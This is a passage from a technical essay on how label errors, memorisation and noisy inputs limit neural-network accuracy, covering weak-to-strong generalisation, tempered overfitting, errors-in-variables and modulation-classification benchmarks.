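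Simulated label errors do less harm than human ones. A small network in Zhu and colleagues' test withstood symmetric errors in nearly 90% of its labels, as did the digit classifiers of Rolnick and colleagues. Human mistakes favour particular wrong answers, such as truck for car, so a network misclassifies some images at much lower error rates. Experiments with symmetric errors therefore underestimate the harm from human errors, while assuming that every error misleads would greatly overestimate it, at least for photographs of ten familiar things. Zhu and colleagues offer the 4% figure only as a conjecture, and specialist labels could be much worse.

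Repeated labels can also miss errors, because they reveal only disagreement. If all three people mistake the same blurred deer for a horse, the vote is unanimous and wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real datasets are incorrect. Depending on where those errors fall, they could mislead a network on 10% of cases or on none.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

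Labels increasingly come from other models, as the weak labels in Mallen and Belrose's experiments do, and Diochnos notes that these labels can be wrong more than half the time in parts of the domain. The best-known experiments with such labels are on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

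They first trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large pretrained model on those labels, and trained a second copy of it on the true ones. The score is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (same student trained on true labels − teacher)

A student scores 0 if it only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels. In a side experiment on photographs, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the same student trained on true labels 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap.

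The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, with training computation spanning seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
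| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students almost always beat their teachers, so the teacher's accuracy was not a ceiling in these experiments. But they fell well short of what true labels would have given. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. On the language tasks, with the weakest teacher and the largest student, the term raised the median share of the gap between teacher and true-label performance that the student recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It lowered performance on some tasks, and none of their methods worked in every setting.

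### Whether the student copies its teacher's mistakes

The ceiling argument implies that these gains should disappear with enough data. Burns and colleagues agree, writing that with infinite data, plain training on weak labels should make the model imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) found signs that a large "student" model trained on a smaller "teacher" model's labels learns some of the teacher's errors. In the chatbot task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment, judged by the true labels, would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on true labels than training to the end. Students also agreed with their teachers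 more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors, despite having more capacity to copy them. The true pattern seems easier for a pretrained model to learn than a smaller model's errors, at least from limited data.

The clearest evidence comes from an appendix, where the group held label accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of error. They trained the student, a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model's features, using 13,000 labels for science questions.

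- When the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could copy it perfectly, the student did little better than the teacher.
- When the errors were random flips, the student ended up far more accurate than its labels.
- When the group added random flips to the labels of a teacher that the student could copy, the student recovered roughly that teacher's accuracy and got no further.

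In the last of these experiments, the random errors averaged out and the systematic ones remained, as the ceiling argument predicts. In another test, the group wrote the teacher's answer into every question, which made the answer trivial to copy, and the average gap recovered fell to 0.002.

Later theory mostly supports the pessimistic reading. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small student network that learns from a still simpler teacher. With abundant data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo the gain. Somerstep and colleagues trace the lasting error in their analysis to biases in both the pretrained model and the weak labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. If the student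 and teacher each know things the other doesn't, a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a 70% teacher and reach 75%. On that account, the gain comes from what the student learned in pretraining, and more weak labels would not increase it indefinitely.

### Closing the gap in 2026

The largest recent gains came from finding the bad labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer was correct, based on the teacher's internal activity. They trained it on one set of questions with known answers, applied it to other sets, and kept only the labels it rated most reliable. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

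| Teacher and its accuracy | Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6% | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1% | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

With the Qwen teacher, about 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. The students therefore succeeded because they saw few errors, and the result is weak evidence about whether errors cancel out. It also doesn't rule out a lower ceiling, because the students trained on true labels got the same number of examples. The filter worked on new questions in a familiar format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

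In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of AI agents at Anthropic. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. True labels contributed to this result, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. One of their better methods, which had recovered 78%, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each case and combines that with the student's own prediction. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it added 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own preferences well enough for it to correct the labels.

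### Checking a real set of labels

Whether a company's labels will mislead a network depends on where the errors fall, which the overall error rate can't show. In the examples above, labels with an 18% error rate misled a network, while labels with a 40% error rate did not. The company can check directly by having experts label a small random sample of cases and comparing their answers with the most common ordinary label for each kind of case.

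The firm that marked every refund request from a business customer as a sales query mislabeled 4% of all tickets. A random sample of 500 tickets would contain about 20 such requests, and the experts would disagree with the firm on all of them. Careless clicking at the same error rate would also produce about 20 disagreements, but they would be scattered over every kind of ticket. More training data would cancel out the scattered errors but not the refund errors.

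An expert sample can also supply the rate of missed diagnoses needed to correct the threshold. If the sample contains 100 patients who have the disease and the records missed 40 of them, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%, which puts the right threshold between 0.25 and 0.35. Any threshold in that range is far better than 0.5, provided that doctors miss all kinds of patients at about the same rate.

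After training, a second check uses the expert labels to compare the network's error with the labellers' error on the same kind of case. Where the labellers' mistakes cancel out, the network should be more accurate than the labels it was trained on and improve as data is added. Where the mistakes mislead the network, it will do no better than those labels and may do worse, as it did on class A.

The most accurate of several labellers isn't always the best teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of students that a student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Even unlimited unlabelled data can't show which situation applies, but a small set of clean labels can. The number of clean labels required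 depends on how many teachers there are and how hard they are to tell apart. It doesn't grow with the complexity of the student, so larger models need not require more clean labels.

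## Whether a network averages over label noise or memorises it

A network can remove random label errors by taking a majority vote among similar examples. If it has enough weights, it can instead interpolate, which means it trains until it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. If it then gives each new case the label of the closest training example, random errors pass into its answers however much data it has. Premise 1 of the ceiling argument would then fail, because the network would never approach the best predictor for its training distribution, and even random noise would leave a floor on its error.

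### Copying one neighbour or polling many

The simplest example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which uses no network and gives a new input the label of the most similar training input. Suppose there are two classes, the input determines the true label, and labellers flip each label with probability 20%. Away from the boundary between the classes, the nearest neighbour has the same true class as the new input, so the rule errs whenever the neighbour's label is wrong, which is 20% of the time. A thousand times as much data would supply a closer neighbour, but its label would be wrong just as often.

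If 20% of the test labels are also wrong, the nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with them whenever exactly one of the two labels, the training label it copies or the test label, is wrong. That happens in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of cases. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with two classes and unlimited data, the rule's error lies between the irreducible error R and 2R(1 − R). Against noisy test labels R is 20% here, so the rule's 32% error is at the top of that range.

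Polling several neighbours and taking the majority gives a lower floor. These figures follow from the binomial distribution.

| Neighbours polled | Wrong on true labels | Disagrees with noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 26.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 20.7% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

Each row gives the error floor for a rule that always polls the same number of neighbours. To approach zero error on true labels, the rule has to poll more neighbours as the training set grows, but their number has to grow more slowly than the set so that they all stay close to the new case. The data are the same in every row, so the floor here comes from the learning method, and changing the method could remove it without correcting any labels.

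### Networks that reproduce the noise rate

Ordinary image networks can behave much like the copying rule. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, then relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. Since 70% of cats kept the right label, a majority vote would have called every cat an animal. They trained a network until it reproduced all the labels. On new photographs, it called roughly 30% of cats objects, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, although no training label identified an image as a cat.

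In another test they mislabelled one class as another at rates from 0 to 100%. The network's mistakes on new images rose almost in step with the noise rate, whereas a majority vote would have switched abruptly at 50%. The pattern disappeared when they stopped training early or used a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs. They conjecture that a network that fits its training labels exactly will reproduce the label frequencies of any group of cases it could learn to recognise, and they prove this for the nearest-neighbour rule.

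*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) gives theoretical support for tempered overfitting in deep networks with binary weights. It covers both the smallest network that fits every noisy label and a typical network that does so. When labels are flipped independently at rate ε, the error is close to 2ε(1 − ε), the same formula as for the nearest neighbour.

Copying noisy labels sometimes produces fewer errors than averaging over them. When labellers marked 55% of class A as B, the majority vote got every A wrong, but a network that copied the labels would get only 55% of them wrong. Making a network average over labels will therefore raise its error on cases where most of the labels are wrong.

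Other networks do average over label noise. Trained on the most diluted digit labels that Rolnick and colleagues used, their best network scored 91%, whereas a rule that copied training labels would have scored about 11%.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A learner can memorise wrong labels and still not repeat them on new cases. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) trained five methods on 4,096 noisy examples in which one input feature mattered and 16 did not. All five reproduced about 99.9% of the training labels. The lowest possible error on new noisy cases was 15%, and the methods exceeded it by very different amounts.

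| Method | Error on new cases |
|---|---|
| Memorise and smooth | 15.1% |
| Random forest (the average of many decision trees) | 15.5% |
| Gradient boosting (many trees, each added to correct the others) | 21.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.5% |
| One full-depth decision tree | 28.1% |

Nikolaou designed the first method to separate memory from prediction. It stores the training examples in a look-up table and returns the stored label for any of them. For an input it has not seen, it takes a majority vote among examples that share the relevant feature. New inputs almost never match a stored one, so the wrong labels in the table do no harm. Similarly, each tree in the forest memorises, but averaging over the trees dilutes any single wrong label.

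*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) classifies learning methods by the error they approach as the training set grows without bound.

| Type of overfitting | Limit of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The irreducible error | Polling a slowly growing number of neighbours |
| Tempered | Above the irreducible error but better than random guessing | Copying the nearest neighbour |
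| Catastrophic | As bad as random guessing, or infinite when predicting a quantity | Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty |

Only a benign learner satisfies premise 1. A tempered one has a floor that more data with the same noise cannot lower.

Kernel regression, the method in the last row, predicts a number for a new case from its similarity to the training cases, and very wide networks can behave like it. The similarity function, or kernel, can be broken down into a series of patterns of decreasing weight. Mallinar and colleagues found that if the weight of the i-th pattern falls as i^(−α), with α above 1, then

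limiting squared error = α·σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and also the irreducible error. For the Laplace kernel, and for the kernel that describes standard very wide networks, α is 1 + 1/d when the data have d dimensions. The limit is therefore 1.5σ² in two dimensions and 1.1σ² in ten. A Gaussian kernel's weights fall faster than any power, and its error grows without limit. A fixed penalty on complicated solutions, known as ridge, brings the limit down to σ² for all of these kernels. The derivation replaces the patterns with random numbers, an approximation that agreed well with experiments.

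Many proofs of benign overfitting assume that the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all such work on neural networks makes this assumption, and studies data of fixed dimension instead. On a learning curve, the input dimension stays fixed while the number of examples grows, so these guarantees eventually stop applying. For regression with a constant share of corrupted labels, *Deep lifts* (2026) proves an upper bound on network error that levels off in proportion to that share. This bound allows for an error floor but doesn't prove that one exists.

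Mallinar and colleagues did find error floors in their network experiments. They trained a large image network to interpolate on CIFAR-10, with the images sorted into animals and vehicles, at several noise rates and on growing training sets. Error rose with the noise rate and levelled off above zero as the training sets grew. A small interpolating network failed on a task whose true answer was always the same, once a few training labels were wrong. On photographs of house numbers, networks stopped at the best point in training approached zero error as data grew, while those trained to the end settled at an error roughly proportional to the noise rate. These datasets were of moderate size at most, and the group left open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

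### Why the regular pattern comes first

Early stopping works because a network learns the true pattern before it fits the wrong labels. In Rolnick and colleagues' explanation, the correctly labelled examples at first outweigh the mislabelled ones in each update, so the network learns the pattern they share. The details peculiar to one mislabelled photograph influence the updates only through that photograph. Once the network predicts the correctly labelled examples confidently, they hardly change it. The mislabelled examples still have a large loss, so they start to dominate the updates, and the network fits them by learning their individual details.

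Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved that a two-layer network trained on simplified images first learns the true classes and then memorises some of the wrong labels. Each image has one patch that shows its class and one of random detail. At the end of the first stage, the network classifies every correctly labelled image correctly and gives the mislabelled ones their true class. By the end of the second stage, it has fitted a constant share of the wrong labels. If test images reuse random detail from the training images, its test error is then at least half the smaller of the rates at which labellers flip the two classes' labels, or 10% if they flip 20% of each class. The proof requires the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of examples.

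Mallinar and colleagues saw the same sequence in a network learning a constant from noisy measurements. Test error neared the irreducible error early, then rose once training error had fallen below that level. The timing makes sense, because training error can fall below the irreducible error only if the network fits noise.

### Ways to restore averaging

If the flips are random, held-out labels with the same noise can be used to decide when to stop training early (early stopping). With 20% flips, a network's disagreement with the noisy labels equals 20% plus 0.6 times its true error, so both are lowest at the same point in training, but the noise makes differences between checkpoints smaller and harder to measure.

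Some rules for when to stop training use only the network's predictions. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization*, tested one in 89 runs on handwritten digits and 280 others. It stops training when predictions are, on average, furthest from both total uncertainty and total certainty. The rule matched established ones with up to 40% of labels wrong, but lost much more accuracy at 60% and above. It also did worse when labelling errors always went to one particular wrong class.

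**Weight decay** penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to bend around a single label. It is the network counterpart of the ridge penalty, which makes tempered kernel regression benign. But the penalty has to be strong enough. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels* that a regularised network can still memorise all the noisy labels if trained long enough.

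**Noise-corrected losses** use the flip rates to convert the network's estimated probability of each true class into a probability of each recorded label before computing the loss. If 20% of labels are flipped, certainty that the true class is A becomes an 80% probability that the recorded label is A. The loss is then lowest when the network is certain, whereas the ordinary loss trains it to give A a probability of 80%. The correction therefore removes the floor that random noise puts under the loss on clean labels.

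Correcting the loss does not remove the incentive to memorise. When a clear A is labelled B, a network that is certain of A has a corrected loss of −ln(0.2), or 1.61. If it switches to B for that one example, its loss falls to 0.22. The correction must be combined with one of the other remedies, and it requires the flip rates, which Yao and colleagues describe as hard to estimate when the noise is heavy or there are many classes.

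**Sample selection** drops examples whose labels look wrong. In an early version, Wilson (1972), *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, removes each training example whose label disagrees with the majority of its three nearest neighbours, then classifies a new point by copying the label of the nearest remaining example. With 20% random flips, the vote would discard about 26% of the examples and cut the share of wrong labels among the rest to about 2.8%, which becomes the new error floor.

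The deep-learning version keeps the examples with the smallest loss, since the network fits those first. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each learns from the examples on which the other has the smallest loss. Dropping too many examples lowers accuracy. Yao and colleagues got better results with an automatic search for how many to keep at each point in training. The search can increase this number again late in training, when the network is less able to change.

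### Whether large networks need these remedies

Yao and colleagues found in 2020 that test accuracy rose and then fell during training on noisy data, regardless of network design or training settings. Newer results for large networks differ. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 photographs of cats and dogs plus 1,400 of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper ones did best after they had fitted every random label, and stopping them early gave no visible benefit. Results were similar with other training recipes and when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

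The conflict with the tempered results is smaller than it looks. In the main experiment, the random labels were all on cars, while the test photographs showed only cats and dogs, which had kept their correct labels in training. When the random labels were on cats and dogs, about half would have been right by chance, so randomising 20% of the labels made only about 10% wrong. The two groups also measured different things, since a network can gain nothing from stopping early and still approach an error above the irreducible error as data grows. But the finding weakens the case for early stopping as a routine precaution with large networks.

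Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out when stopping helps in a kernel model, where a share ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a simple rule. Let μ₁ be the strength of the part of the kernel that learns the rule and μ₂ the strength of the part that can fit individual labels. Stopping early helps only if

μ₁/μ₂ > 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The threshold is about 1.03 with 10% random labels and 0.83 with 20%. Above it, the model has too little separate capacity for exceptions, so fitting them distorts the rule. At the threshold, training to the end gives the lowest error that any kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time. For one kernel, stopping early helped only when more than about 26% of labels were random, and then it lowered error by a few tenths of a percentage point. The model's input dimension grows with the number of examples, so its results don't establish what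 happens on a learning curve where the input dimension is fixed.

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that when noise is high relative to the amount of data, test loss can start rising again as networks become very wide. They saw this on digits and small photographs, and on car photographs with real labelling errors. In their simplified model, with noise variance σ², d input dimensions and n examples, the loss that noise adds approaches σ²·d/n as networks get wider. Ten times as much data cuts this added loss to a tenth, so in this model noise increases the data needed to reach a given loss but doesn't limit how low the loss can go. Strong weight decay lowered the loss most at intermediate widths, so it is worth choosing the width again after adding it.

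Label noise may also damage only one part of the network. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared which images a network's inner layers represent as similar. In very wide networks, moderate label noise barely changed these groupings but strongly changed the last layer's scores. Refitting only the last layer on a small set of clean labels would be an easy repair to try. Zhu and colleagues' simple classifier on pretrained features scored far above the roughly 60% that a copying rule would score on the "Worst" human labels.

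### Telling the two cases apart

Noisy test labels make it hard to recognise a network that has memorised label noise. In the example with 20% flips, the copying rule's error levels off at 32% and the polling rule's at 20%, and either could be mistaken for the irreducible error of a hard task. On clean test labels, the copying rule's error stays at 20% while the polling rule's approaches zero.

The test is therefore to compare two learning curves measured on clean test labels, one for networks trained until they reproduce every training label and one for regularised networks, with regularisation strength chosen separately at each training size.

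| Interpolated curve | Regularised curve | Likely explanation | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | Keeps falling | Memorised noise | Regularise, then add data |
| Keeps falling | Keeps falling | Noise averages out | Add data |
| Levels off | Levels off at about the same error | Another cause, such as ambiguous inputs | Look for that cause |
| Levels off | Levels off at a higher error | Most labels wrong on some cases, or too much regularisation | Weaken the penalty, then check labels |

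The learning curves have to cover a wide range of training-set sizes, because a slow decline in error looks flat over a narrow range. If a network copies the label errors, its error rate on each kind of case in an expert-labelled sample should also be close to the share of wrong training labels for that kind of case.

Memorisation can also be tested without clean labels, by training two networks on separate halves of the data and counting how often they disagree on new cases. With 20% of labels flipped, two rules that each copy the nearest neighbour's label disagree 32% of the time, while two that take the majority label of 21 neighbours disagree about 0.2% of the time. In Nikolaou's example, two nearest-neighbour rules disagreed on 30% of cases and two random forests on 1.4%. On 15 real datasets with label noise, choosing the method whose two copies agreed most often lost 60% less accuracy,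 relative to the best available choice, than choosing by held-out labels. Agreement does not reveal systematic label errors, though, since two networks that have both learned to send business refunds to the sales team will agree on every one.

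## Whether the inputs contain enough information

Even with correct labels and a training method that averages over errors, a network can stop improving because its inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Such a limit supports premise 3 of the ceiling argument only if the inputs the network receives in use differ in quality from those it was trained on.

### Two overlapping classes

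Suppose a sensor gives one reading per case. Readings for class A centre on −1 and readings for class B on +1, the classes are equally common, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. No predictor using a single reading can be more accurate than the rule that answers B when the reading is above zero and A otherwise. That rule gets an A case wrong when noise raises the reading by more than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time, and it gets B cases wrong equally often.

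A natural way for a learner to estimate the threshold from examples is to put it halfway between the average readings of the two classes. With n examples per class, this gives an error about 6/n percentage points above the limit, so a hundred examples per class are enough to come within a tenth of a point of it. Taking several independent readings of each case lowers the limit itself, because averaging k readings divides the noise by the square root of k.

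| Readings per case | Lowest possible error | Error after training on 10 cases per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.13% | 0.17% |

A learner learns a more accurate rule from twenty training cases with four readings each than from a billion cases with one reading each. To reach that accuracy, it also needs four readings of every new case. If it gets only one, its error can't fall below 15.9%, even if it trained on four.

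The readings have to be independent, but a badly mounted sensor may shift every reading of a case in the same direction. If half of the noise variance is common to all readings of a case, four readings give an error of 10.3%, and no number of readings gets it below 7.9%. Repeated measurement misses shared errors for the same reason that repeated labelling misses systematic label errors.

Inputs can also be exact but incomplete. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated tasks whose irreducible error can be calculated exactly. In one, a model reads a memo about a company and predicts whether it will default on its debts. The outcome depends on eight facts about the company, its sector, the state of the economy and a small random adjustment that no memo reveals.

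| Left out of the memo | Irreducible error | Irreducible error without the random adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% | 0% |
| Cash buffer | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Cash buffer and debts due soon | 16.7% | 15.8% |

Leaving out one fact quadruples the irreducible error, even though every memo is accurate and every outcome is correct. A lender in the middle row would gain more than eight points by adding the cash buffer to the memo, compared with less than one point by removing the random adjustment.

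### Noise in training and noise in use

Flawed inputs are harder to reason about when they are flawed only in training or only in deployment. Suppose a model predicts a quantity that always equals the true input, so the correct function is a line with slope 1. The true inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor adds independent noise with variance 1.

The usual fitting method, least squares, sets the slope to the covariance of the readings and the answers, divided by the variance of the readings. The noise has nothing to do with the answers, so it leaves the covariance at 1. But it raises the variance of the readings from 1 to 2, so the learned slope is one half. In general,

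learned slope = true slope × s²/(s² + u²)

where s² is the variance of the true inputs and u² the variance of the noise. Statisticians call this the errors-in-variables problem. The formula doesn't contain the number of examples. With 100 examples the fitted slope typically lies within 0.05 of one half, and with a million it lies within 0.0005, so more data only makes the model surer of the wrong slope.

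Whether one half is wrong depends on the inputs. The table gives the average squared error with unlimited training data, for inputs and noise that follow a bell curve. A model that always guessed the average would have an error of 1.

| Training inputs | Inputs in use | Learned slope | Squared error | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | Clean | ½ | 0.25 | 0 |
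| Noisy | Noisy | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean | Noisy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the inputs are noisy at both stages, one half is the right slope, because part of an extreme reading is probably noise and the best guess lies closer to the average. The error of 0.5 is then irreducible, and premise 3 fails. Premise 3 holds in the two rows where the stages differ. In the last row, a company that cleans its training inputs and then installs cheap sensors gets twice the error it would have had with noisy training inputs, and its model does no better than one that ignores the sensor.

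The company can remove the floor in the second row without clean data if it knows how noisy its readings are. It could estimate the noise variance, u², by measuring some cases twice, because the difference between two readings of the same case has variance 2u². Dividing the learned slope by s²/(s² + u²) restores the true slope, and more data then brings the model closer to the right answer. As with the missed diagnoses, the limit comes from the default method, and a small amount of extra information removes it.

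The same problem can affect classifiers. In the two-class example, suppose that 90% of cases belong to class A. The best threshold for noisy readings rises from 0 to about 1.1, because a reading of 1 now comes more often from a noisy A than from a B. A network that learned this threshold would misclassify about 7% of cases with the old sensor. With a perfect sensor, every B case would read exactly 1 and the network would classify it as A, so the error would rise to 10% even though the class could be determined exactly from each new reading. If the classes are equally common, the threshold stays at 0 and changing the sensor does no harm.

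### Radio signals at different noise levels

Radio engineers can set the noise level exactly, so modulation recognition shows how the limit on accuracy changes with noise. The ratio of signal power to noise power is measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equal, at −12 dB the noise is about 16 times as strong as the signal, and at 12 dB the reverse is true. Harper, Thornton and Larson (2023), in *Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on a million signals, with 24 modulations and 26 noise levels in equal proportions, and tested them on 1.5 million others. Random guessing would score 4.2%.

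| Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| −20 dB | 4% |
| −12 dB | 8% |
| −8 dB | 19% |
| −4 dB | 36% |
| 0 dB | 58% |
| 4 dB | 82% |
| 8 dB | 97% |
| 12 dB and above | 99% |

The network's average accuracy is 63.7%, but this depends heavily on how many test signals are too noisy to classify. Excluding signals at the four noisiest levels would raise the average to about 74% without any change to the network.

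Better designs improved accuracy at moderate noise levels. The best network reached 82% at 4 dB, where an earlier design by the same group had reached 75%. Below −12 dB, all the designs they compared stayed close to chance. One would expect this pattern if the noisiest signals lack the information needed to classify them, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a network's error only gives an upper bound on the irreducible error.

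An older benchmark shows that a weak network's errors can easily be mistaken for a lack of information in the signal. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) argued that 100% accuracy was unlikely on its simulated signals even when the noise was weak. Each example was only 128 samples long. Two of the analogue modulations carried a recorded voice, and whenever the speaker paused, both became the same plain wave, which no network could tell apart. A signal with eight phases also looks like one with four if its symbols happen to use only four of them, but this should be rare. Each example holds at least eight symbols, and the chance that eight random symbols all fall on one of the two matching sets of four phases is below 1%.

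Ramjee, Ju and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Deep Learning for Automatic Modulation Classification*, used a ten-modulation version of these data. On strong signals, they reported 75% accuracy for O'Shea and colleagues' design and 92% for two designs of their own. So the network's design accounted for at least 17 of the original 25 percentage points of error.

### Choosing the noise level for training

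The four combinations suggest that a network should train on signals about as noisy as those it will classify. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Efficient Training of Deep Classifiers for Wireless Source Identification* by training a separate network for each noise level, using only simulated signals at that level. Each network trained on about 5% of the training data. In classifying ten modulations, the separate networks averaged 60.5% accuracy, against 63.0% for one network trained on all the data. In identifying which of 15 Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and Zigbee channels a signal came from, they averaged 90.2%, against 89.7% for the single network.

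The networks trained on a single level typically did better than the network trained on all levels where signals were weak, and worse where signals were strong. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network trained on all levels relies on patterns that disappear in heavy noise. Matching the training data to the test level mattered more than the amount of data. At every test level, networks trained on 12.5% of the data, spread evenly over all levels, did worse than networks trained only on the 5% from that level.

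They then used a search procedure to add other noise levels for as long as accuracy on held-out signals improved. For modulations it chose three to five of the 20 levels, and the resulting networks matched or beat the one trained on all the data at every test level. Contrary to the simple rule of matching, if the estimate of the noise in use is slightly off, training on signals that are 2 or 4 dB too clean is nearly always better than training on signals that are too noisy. Perhaps cleaner signals make the pattern easier to find from a limited number of examples, an effect that the calculation with unlimited data leaves out.

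This approach requires an estimate of the noise in each new signal. Ramjee and colleagues instead looked for a single network that could handle every signal-to-noise level. They found that training on just two levels, 18 dB and 0 dB, came close to the accuracy of training on all 20 and took a tenth of the time. Including the 0 dB signals helped the network handle moderate noise, and including the 18 dB signals kept it accurate on clear ones. When they trained one of their designs only on very noisy signals, its accuracy was about 10%, which is chance for ten modulations. If the noise has wiped out the pattern, even a large number of such signals is almost useless for training.

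### Estimating the irreducible error

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, show how to estimate the irreducible error of a two-class problem by averaging the probability of the less likely answer across cases. The method requires soft labels, which give the probability of each answer for every case, but neither the inputs nor a model. With exact probabilities for 10,000 cases, the estimate lies within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

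The exact label probabilities for real photographs are unknown, so researchers ask several people to label each one and use the share of votes for each label as an estimate. Doctors who disagree over a scan could supply votes in the same way. With few voters, this method underestimates uncertainty on average, because voters can agree by luck on an uncertain case. The average underestimate follows from the binomial distribution.

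| Labellers per case | Estimate when the true split is 80–20 | Estimate when the true split is 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 16% | 25% |
| 10 | 20% | 38% |
| 50 | 20% | 44% |
| Correct value | 20% | 50% |

Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias is never upward, and that it shrinks quickly for clear cases and slowly for cases near 50–50. Most photographs are clear, so the bias is usually small. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, sorted into animals and other things and labelled by about 50 people each, the 2022 analysis could not rule out a bias of 56 points. Their newer analysis limits it to 0.3 points, provided that the irreducible error is no more than 0.05%.

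Votes gathered under the wrong conditions can make the estimated limit too high, as happened with votes on shrunken CIFAR-10 pictures. When a vision transformer network beat that limit, Ishida and colleagues first suspected that it had overfitted the test images. Its error rose on a fresh set of test images but stayed below the limit. They then drew the test labels from the votes, and the network's error matched or slightly exceeded the limit. For small pictures of clothing, where they used votes for both the estimate and the test labels, the estimated limit was 3.5% and a standard network's error was 3.9%, leaving little room for improvement.

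Ushio and colleagues also offer a way to correct distorted probabilities, such as those from overly cautious labellers, using one actual outcome per case. The procedure sorts the cases by stated probability and replaces the stated values with the frequencies observed among the outcomes, keeping the order. The estimate of irreducible error then approaches the true value as cases are added, as long as the labellers ranked the cases correctly. Without a correct ranking, probabilities that match the observed frequencies can still give a wrong estimate. If half of all cases are positive and a labeller gives every case a 50% chance, the probabilities match the frequencies perfectly, but the estimated irreducible error is 50% even if the inputs determine every answer.

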